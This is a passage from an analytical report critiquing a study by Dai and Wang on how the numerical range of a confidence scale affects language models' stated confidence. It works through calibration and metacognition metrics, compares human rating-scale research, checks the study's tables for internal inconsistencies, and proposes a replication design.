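The test with reversed labels supports the same conclusion. When the lower bound stood for certainty, GPT-5.2's M-ratio on the 0–100 scale was 0.91, compared with 0.94 with the usual labels. If it had still written 95 whenever it was confident, its confidence would have ranked its answers backwards. At least one model can therefore follow an unfamiliar definition of the end points, so the problem on the 60–100 scale probably wasn't a complete failure to read the instruction.

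The preference for round numbers itself is well supported. On the 3–38 scale, only seven of the 36 possible values are multiples of five, but they made up between 58% and 68% of the reports. The preference also persisted on the 0–20 scale, which worked best. On MMLU, 61% of GPT-5.2's reports on that scale were multiples of five, compared with 94% on the 0–100 scale. The two figures aren't really comparable, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the preference was weaker. An 18 on the 0–20 scale stands for the same confidence as a 90 on the 0–100 scale but doesn't count as round, because the multiples of five on the shorter scale correspond to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. GPT-5.2 seems to have switched from one set of round numbers to another, which happened to work slightly better.

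The evidence that 100 is an especially strong anchor is weaker. Dai and Wang draw this conclusion because M-ratio was 0.02 lower on the 0–97 scale than on the 0–100 scale for every model. But M-ratio also fell by 0.02 for five of the six models on the 20–100 scale, which includes 100, and they treat that change as negligible. It is hard to see why a difference of that size should count as evidence in only one of the two cases.

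They also examined the probabilities of individual number tokens, a more direct test of whether a model favors some numbers regardless of its confidence. This analysis covers the 0–100 and 0–20 scales but none of the narrowed ones. For 60–100, the explanation is based on the width of the bands and the small share of out-of-range reports, from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 5.8% for Qwen3-30B. These reports are presumably below 60, such as a 50 for a low-confidence answer.

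Confidence reports can also crowd near the top of a scale that hasn't been narrowed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Cacioli in which chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Raising the scale's lower bound could hardly make such a model's reports less informative. Dai and Wang could find a loss of sensitivity because their larger models had some to begin with.

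### Rating scales in people

People also like round numbers. Tekin and Roediger (2017), in *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence and accuracy*, describe an earlier study in which Mickes and colleagues gave people a 99-point scale. Many of them answered in steps of five, so they were using roughly a 20-point scale, and the relationship between confidence and accuracy was similar for them and for people given an actual 20-point scale. Rounding to the nearest five therefore isn't necessarily harmful.

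Tekin and Roediger tested 192 students. Half memorized words and the other half memorized faces. The students then saw a mixture of old and new items, said whether they had seen each one before, and rated their confidence. Each student used one of four scales: 1–4, 1–5, 1–20 or 1–100. To compare the scales, the researchers divided the longer ones into equal parts, so that a 5 on the 5-point scale corresponded to 17–20 on the 20-point scale and 81–100 on the 100-point scale.

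Accuracy rose with confidence in much the same way on every scale. Among the words that students said they had seen, about 44% of the least confident judgments and 88% of the most confident ones were correct. For faces, the figures were 53% and 95%. The one exception was that students with the 4-point scale were more accurate at a given level of confidence in the word test than those with the 100-point scale (68% against 60% on average), but this difference didn't recur with faces.

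Tekin and Roediger's experiment differed too much from Dai and Wang's for the results to clearly contradict each other. Only 24 students used each scale in each test, so Tekin and Roediger could easily have missed a difference as small as the one between the 0–20 and 0–100 scales in language models. They also compared accuracy at matching levels of confidence rather than calculating ECE or M-ratio. All four of their scales started at 1, so they varied the number of steps without narrowing the range.

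The closest human parallel to the 60–100 scale comes from a study by Dodson and Dobolyi, which Tekin and Roediger also describe. People picked a face from a police line-up and rated their confidence on one of nine scales. Some of the numerical scales ran from 0 to 100 and others from 50 to 100. The relationship between confidence and accuracy was generally the same on all nine. People seem to cope with a raised lower bound better than the six models did. But a 50–100 scale is wider than a 60–100 scale, and its users chose among 6 or 11 marked values (50, 60, 70 and so on), whereas the models had to choose from every integer in the range. Giving a model the same short list of values would make the comparison fairer and show whether the models struggle to use the range or to choose a number from it.

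Other results suggest that even very coarse scales can work for people. *The relationship between confidence and accuracy with verbal and verbal + numeric confidence scales* (Tekin, Lin and Roediger, 2018) found that high confidence in a line-up choice went with high accuracy on scales with only two or four levels. But for the language models, the six-level 0–5 scale was the worst of the coarser scales. Part of this difference comes from what the researchers measured. A police officer who wants to know whether "highly confident" witnesses are usually right needs only the top level to be accurate. M-ratio reflects metacognitive sensitivity, and a scale with few levels can lose some of it even if its top level is perfectly accurate.

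More steps on the scale aren't always better for people either. Tekin and Roediger cite an experiment by Benjamin and colleagues in which people's memory appeared worse with eight response options than with two. But in that experiment the rating replaced the yes-or-no answer, whereas in Dai and Wang's prompt and Tekin and Roediger's procedure, confidence comes after the answer.

### Other tests of scales in language models

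Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, had already varied the scale in a larger comparison of 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 sets of questions. Their scales were a percentage, a decimal between 0 and 1, five letters from E to A, and five phrases from "very low" to "very high". The largest improvements they describe came from other changes to the prompt. Small models gave the most reliable reports when asked for the probability that the answer was correct instead of a confidence score. Large models did best with a prompt that combined this wording with a longer description of what the number should mean and five examples, which brought their ECE down to about 0.07.

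The same prompt also slightly increased resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects how informative the reports are. Resolution was low for most of the models. So in this study too, changing how researchers asked for confidence improved both calibration and informativeness.

The letters and phrases also show that a coarser scale can change ECE solely through how its levels are converted to numbers. Yang and colleagues converted their five levels to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while the top of Dai and Wang's 0–5 scale becomes 1.0. Suppose a model always chooses the highest level and is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.1 with the first conversion and 0.2 with the second, although its behavior is the same and its sensitivity is zero in both cases. Some of the high ECE on the 0–5 scale may therefore come from converting the top level to 1.0.

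Researchers have also studied scales for models that judge other models' work. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compares confidence reports on 0–1 and 0–100 scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies the models' grades rather than their confidence, and finds that the grades agree best with human grades on a 0–5 scale. In Dai and Wang's experiment, 0–5 was the worst of the coarser scales for confidence. The best scale for one kind of number may be a poor choice for another, so the 0–20 result is a reason to test scales for each use rather than adopt 0–20 everywhere.

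None of these three studies repeats the comparison between 0–100 and 60–100. Repeating it would take little effort, since all three tests and the weights of four of Dai and Wang's six models are public. A replication that published the individual answers and confidence reports would let others calculate ECE, AUROC and mean confidence on every narrowed scale, including the two for which no ECE is available.

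## What the scale experiment's figures can and cannot show

All six of Dai and Wang's models had a higher ECE on the 60–100 scale than on the 0–100 scale. We can't infer from this alone how the models' reports changed, because a model can respond to a narrowed scale in several ways, some of which lower ECE.

### Three responses to a narrowed scale

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and reports its confidence on a 0–100 scale.

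| Report | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 |
| 70 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

The model is overconfident at every confidence value it reports, so its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, 0.885 − 0.77 = 0.115. Its AUROC is 0.751. A researcher then asks the same questions but has the model report confidence on a 60–100 scale, and the model gives the same answers.

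If the model follows the instruction exactly, it rescales its reports in proportion. A report of 95 becomes 98, which is 95% of the way from 60 to 100. Likewise, 90 becomes 96 and 70 becomes 88. Normalizing these reports gives 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 again, so ECE and AUROC don't change.

The model might instead report the same numbers as before, perhaps because it uses 95 for "95% likely to be right" on any scale. On the new scale, 95, 90 and 70 normalize to 0.875, 0.75 and 0.25. Each is a little below the accuracy at that value, so the model looks underconfident and its ECE falls to 0.0575. The AUROC is still 0.751 because the order of the reports is the same.

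The model might instead shift its reports toward the top of the scale, writing 100 where it used to write 95 or 90, and 98 where it used to write 70. Its mean normalized confidence would rise to 0.99 and its ECE to 0.22. AUROC would fall to 0.709 because answers that used to get 95 would tie with those that used to get 90.

Crowding is the only one of these responses that raises ECE in the example, but keeping the old numbers can also raise it for a model that is less overconfident to begin with. GPT-5.2 was right on 81% of its answers. If its average report on the 0–100 scale was 86, which is compatible with its reported ECE of 0.08, the same numbers on the 60–100 scale would have a normalized mean of 0.65. That is 0.16 below its accuracy, so its ECE would be at least 0.16, the figure Dai and Wang report. GPT-5.2's ECE could therefore have doubled because the model became underconfident.

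### The spread of the reports

The width of the range containing the middle 90% of a model's reports is better evidence of what the model did. The widths below are in points, converted from Dai and Wang's percentages.

| Model | On 0–100 | On 60–100, if rescaled in proportion | On 60–100, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 10.5 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
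| LLaMA-4-Scout | 9.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

All six bands are narrower than both the old bands and the ones that proportional rescaling would produce, so crowding fits best.

The width doesn't show where on the scale the reports cluster. If nearly all of GPT-5.2's reports lie within three points of each other and its accuracy is still 0.81, an ECE of 0.16 means that its normalized confidence averages either about 0.97, which corresponds to reports around 99, or about 0.65, which corresponds to reports around 86. Dai and Wang write that the reports cluster near the ceiling, which fits 99. Publishing the mean report for each scale would show which is correct.

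Qwen3-235B's figures are barely consistent with nearly all its reports being near the ceiling. At an accuracy of 0.79, a model that reported 100 for every answer would have an ECE of 0.21, which is what Dai and Wang report for Qwen3-235B on the 60–100 scale. If nearly all its reports were near the ceiling, its mean normalized confidence would therefore have to be about 0.99 or more, even after allowing for rounding. Its accuracy may also have been lower on that scale. The table that shows steady accuracy covers only the scales that start at 0, not the narrowed ones.

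The choice of bins could also affect the comparison. Ten equal-width bins are each ten points wide on the 0–100 scale but four points wide on the 60–100 scale, so overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel within a bin on the first scale may not cancel on the second. If the models' reports did cluster near the top of the scale, bin width matters little, because nearly all the reports fall in one or two bins. Dai and Wang recalculated ECE with 15 and 20 bins for only two models on MMLU, and only on the 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100 scales.

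### Reports below the bottom of the scale

A small share of the reports on the 60–100 scale were clearly out of range. Dai and Wang exclude replies that don't follow the required format, but they don't make clear whether this includes numbers outside the scale.

If a model uses numbers below the scale's minimum to express low confidence, excluding those reports could remove its least confident answers. Suppose that in the crowded example the model reported 50 instead of 98 for 5 of its 20 doubtful answers, and 4 of those 5 were wrong. Keeping these as the lowest reports gives an AUROC of 0.715, while dropping them gives 0.664. The difference is slightly larger than the loss from crowding itself. Keeping them causes a different problem for ECE, because a report of 50 normalizes to −0.25, below every bin.

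### One threshold on different scales

The fall in M-ratio is harder to interpret than the rise in ECE. The latest version of Dai and Wang's paper defines meta-d′ with the formula for type 2 d′, which compares the shares of right and wrong answers that have high confidence. The result therefore depends on the threshold for high confidence, and the paper's normalized thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 correspond to different reports on each scale.

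| Scale | Lowest report above 0.9 | Lowest report above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 | 48 |
| 0–100 | 91 | 96 |
| 20–100 | 93 | 97 |
| 40–100 | 95 | 98 |
| 60–100 | 97 | 99 |

GPT-5.2's most common report on the 0–100 scale was 95. With the 0.9 threshold, a 95 counts as high confidence on the 0–100, 20–100 and 40–100 scales but not on the 60–100 scale. With the 0.95 threshold, it doesn't count as high on any of them, because only values above 0.95 count.

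With the 0.9 threshold, only the top value counts as high on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, so a report of 9 out of 10 is grouped with a report of 0. On the 0–20 scale, 19 also counts as high. Part of that scale's advantage over the two coarser ones may therefore come from the threshold. The threshold can't explain all of it, because ECE doesn't use this threshold and was also lowest on the 0–20 scale.

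The invented model shows how misleading a fixed threshold can be. The table below applies the printed formula to the model's 100 answers, with Dai and Wang's correction of adding 0.5 to each of the four counts so that no share is exactly 0 or 1.

| Response to the 60–100 scale | AUROC | Type 2 d′, threshold 0.9 | Type 2 d′, threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescales in proportion (same as on 0–100) | 0.751 | 0.95 | −0.45 |
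| Keeps its old numbers | 0.751 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Crowds at the ceiling | 0.709 | 0.45 | 1.28 |

With the 0.9 threshold, keeping the old numbers lowers type 2 d′ from 0.95 to −0.45, even though the reports separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before. No report is above the threshold, so the shares of right and wrong answers above it come entirely from the correction. These shares are 0.5/78 for the 77 right answers and 0.5/24 for the 23 wrong ones, and d′ is negative only because there are fewer wrong answers.

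When the model crowds its reports, type 2 d′ falls by half with one threshold and rises from −0.45 to 1.28 with the other, while AUROC falls slightly. Real tests have more answers and more varied reports, so they would rarely give such extreme results. But the fall in M-ratio that Dai and Wang report could be much larger or smaller than the real loss of sensitivity. In their tables for the narrowed scales, they give one value of meta-d′ per scale and don't say which threshold it belongs to.

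The bootstrap intervals don't account for any distortion from the threshold. They estimate how much the result would vary with a different sample of questions by repeatedly resampling the answers, but every resample uses the same threshold.

### What M-ratio was divided by

M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, and d′ should measure skill at the task. But Dai and Wang's printed formula for d′, like meta-d′, uses how often confidence is above a threshold for right answers and for wrong answers. If both use the same threshold, they are identical and M-ratio is always 1. Cacioli described this problem for open-ended questions.

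The paper doesn't make clear how Dai and Wang calculated d′ and meta-d′. They say that d′ uses the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion" but give no value for it. They also mention keeping the type 2 criteria in proportion to the type 1 criterion, which is part of the standard meta-d′ fit, so their software may have used a better method than the printed formulas. Their reported M-ratios, averaged over the three tests, range from 0.40 to 0.95, so they can't have used the same threshold for d′ and meta-d′.

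Dividing each reported meta-d′ by its M-ratio recovers d′, which is between 1.91 and 2.01 for all six models on the 0–100 scale and the three narrowed ones. d′ should stay about the same when only the confidence scale changes, because the task is the same. But it should differ between models with different accuracy, and it hardly does. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 got 85% of the questions right and Qwen3-30B got 72%, yet their recovered d′ values are 2.07 and 2.00. On a two-choice test, unbiased models with those accuracies would have d′ values of 2.07 and 1.17. MMLU has four choices, so the conversion isn't exact, but the gap should still be much larger than 0.07.

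The reported M-ratios are therefore close to half of meta-d′ and barely adjust for differences in skill between models. This weakens the claim that GPT-5.2 uses its information more efficiently than Qwen3-30B does. It matters less when comparing one model on two scales, since the model's skill should be the same on both.

### Checking the tables against each other

Some of the figures Dai and Wang published are inconsistent with each other, however they calculated meta-d′. The checks below are this report's own arithmetic on the numbers in the paper's tables and text, so anyone can repeat them.

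Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. It was right on 78% of all its answers, so it must have been right on about 76% of the answers where it reported less than 100. A user who knows whether Gemini reported 100 therefore learns almost nothing about whether the answer is right.

This limits its AUROC. Let h be the share of right answers with a report of 100, and f the share of wrong answers with a report of 100. In the best case, every wrong answer below 100 has lower confidence than every right answer. The wrong answers at 100 can't have lower confidence than any right answer, but they tie with the right answers at 100, and each tie counts half. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

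(1 − f) + hf / 2

For Gemini, h is 0.684 × 0.79 / 0.78 = 0.693, and f is 0.684 × 0.21 / 0.22 = 0.653. The limit is 0.347 + 0.226, or about 0.57, but Dai and Wang report 0.79.

Even with the most favourable unrounded values, the limit rises only to about 0.60. The accuracy figure of 0.78 is also doubtful, because Gemini's accuracies on the three tests were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.70, which average 0.757. Using 0.757 raises the limit to about 0.62, still far below 0.79.

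Averaging over the tests cannot explain the difference either. On MMLU alone, Gemini reported 100 for 66.1% of its answers, which limits its AUROC there to at most 0.58. For the average AUROC to reach 0.79, the other two tests would need to average about 0.89. If Gemini reported 100 about as often on those two tests as it did overall, more than 90% of the answers it rated 100 on them would have to be right. But if 83% of such answers were right on MMLU and 79% on average across the three tests, the average for the other two is only 77%.

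Qwen3-30B's reported AUROC of 0.74 probably fails the same check. Dai and Wang say that when a model gave its most common confidence value, its accuracy was 10 to 29 points below that value. The 29-point gap may be Qwen3-30B's, since it was the least accurate model and its most common value was 100. If so, its AUROC can't exceed 0.64, or 0.69 if its accuracy is taken as the average across the separate tests.

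In the table of averages, all six models' accuracies are 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the mean of their accuracies on the three tests. Neither rounding nor weighting the tests by their number of questions accounts for the gap. For Qwen3-30B, the accuracies on the three tests are 0.72, 0.62 and 0.58, which average 0.64, but the table lists 0.68.

Another check compares the spread of the reports with ECE. On the 0–100 scale, Qwen3-30B reported 100 for 55.8% of its answers, so the band containing the middle 90% of its reports must reach up to 100. The band is 7.8 points wide, so it starts at 92.2, and only the lowest 5% of reports can be below that. Even if all of those were 0, mean confidence would be at least

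0.558 × 1 + 0.392 × 0.922 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.919

At an accuracy of 0.68, ECE must be at least 0.24, but Dai and Wang report 0.17. Rounding changes the minimum by less than 0.01, and using the lower accuracy of 0.64 raises it to 0.28.

This second mismatch affects the main result because Dai and Wang also report an ECE of 0.24 for Qwen3-30B on the 60–100 scale. If the model's reported spread is right, its ECE was already that high on the 0–100 scale, and there is no evidence that narrowing the scale raised it. If the reported ECE for the 0–100 scale is right, the spread must be wrong, and the spread is the best evidence that the models' reports clustered at the top of the scale.

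The other five models pass this check, so their reported rises could be real. Gemini only just passes, since its minimum and reported values are both 0.15.

We can't tell from the mismatches which figures are wrong or how the errors arose. They could come from combining results from different runs or versions of an analysis, or from mistakes in copying numbers. The mismatches also don't show that the scale makes no difference, but the exact sizes of the changes in ECE and M-ratio shouldn't carry much weight until someone can recompute them.

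### What a decisive repetition would record

Dai and Wang link to a project page and a code repository, but their statement about released materials doesn't mention the models' individual replies. Even without the replies, counts of right and wrong answers at each confidence value, for each model, test and scale, would resolve most of the mismatches. Anyone could use them to calculate mean confidence, AUROC, type 2 d′ at any threshold and ECE with any equal-width bins. With 13 scales, 6 models and 3 tests, there would be 234 lists of counts, most of them probably short because the models use so few different values.

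A new experiment could also test the explanation by comparing each model's reports on the same question under the 0–100 and 60–100 scales. If a model rescales in proportion, a question that got 70 on the first scale will get about 88 on the second. If it keeps its old numbers, the question will get 70 again, and if it gives mostly reports near the top of the scale, perhaps 98. A model might also rescale its high reports but keep its low ones, and averaging over all the questions could hide this.

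The researcher could keep the answers, and therefore accuracy, the same on every scale by having the model answer each question once, then asking for its confidence in that answer in a separate conversation for each scale. But rating a finished answer may differ from giving an answer and a rating together, so some questions should also use the original prompt.

To test the raised lower bound by itself, a researcher could have the model choose from 11 permitted values, either from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 or from 50 to 100 in steps of 5. Both lists normalize to the same 11 numbers and contain only multiples of five. If the model does equally well with both, raising the lower bound isn't harmful in itself, at least up to 50.

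The effect of the prompt's wording also needs to be tested. Dai and Wang told the models that 60 meant "no confidence at all", so a model that kept its old numbers was making a mistake. If the prompt instead asked for the percentage chance of being right, with 60 as the lowest permitted report, a model would be correct to keep its old numbers for any answer with at least a 60% chance. The researcher would then need to divide the reports by 100 instead of normalizing them, which would change the ECE of the same reports in the invented example from 0.0575 to 0.115.

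Measuring confidence in other ways would also help. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-Based Confidence Estimates for Classification* distinguishes confidence that a model states from confidence based on repeated samples of its answer or on token probabilities. If the AUROC of stated confidence fell on the narrowed scale while the AUROCs of the other two stayed the same, the model would still have the information that separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones, but its reports would convey less of it.

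Token confidence needs careful documentation. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, point out that researchers rarely state their measurement choices. For stated confidence, anyone repeating the experiment should record the full prompt, the exact model version, the unedited reply and the rule for handling numbers outside the scale.

The researcher should settle the scoring rules before seeing the results, including how to pool rare confidence values for ECE. Tekin and Roediger similarly merged the two lowest ratings in *The range of confidence scales* because people rarely used them.

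The test also needs enough wrong answers. With 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.017, so comparing two independent sets of that size wouldn't reliably detect a fall of 0.04 like the one in the crowded example. Collecting confidence reports on both scales for the same answers would help, because much of the chance variation would then affect both AUROCs equally. To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher should resample whole questions so that each question's reports on the different scales stay together.

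Cacioli's study shows the value of publishing the data as well as the plan. He registered his hypotheses for three of his four models before the analysis, but he later dropped M-ratio, which the plan specified, and registering the plan didn't prevent the marking errors. Because he had kept the models' answers, he could re-mark them all and print the old results beside the new ones.
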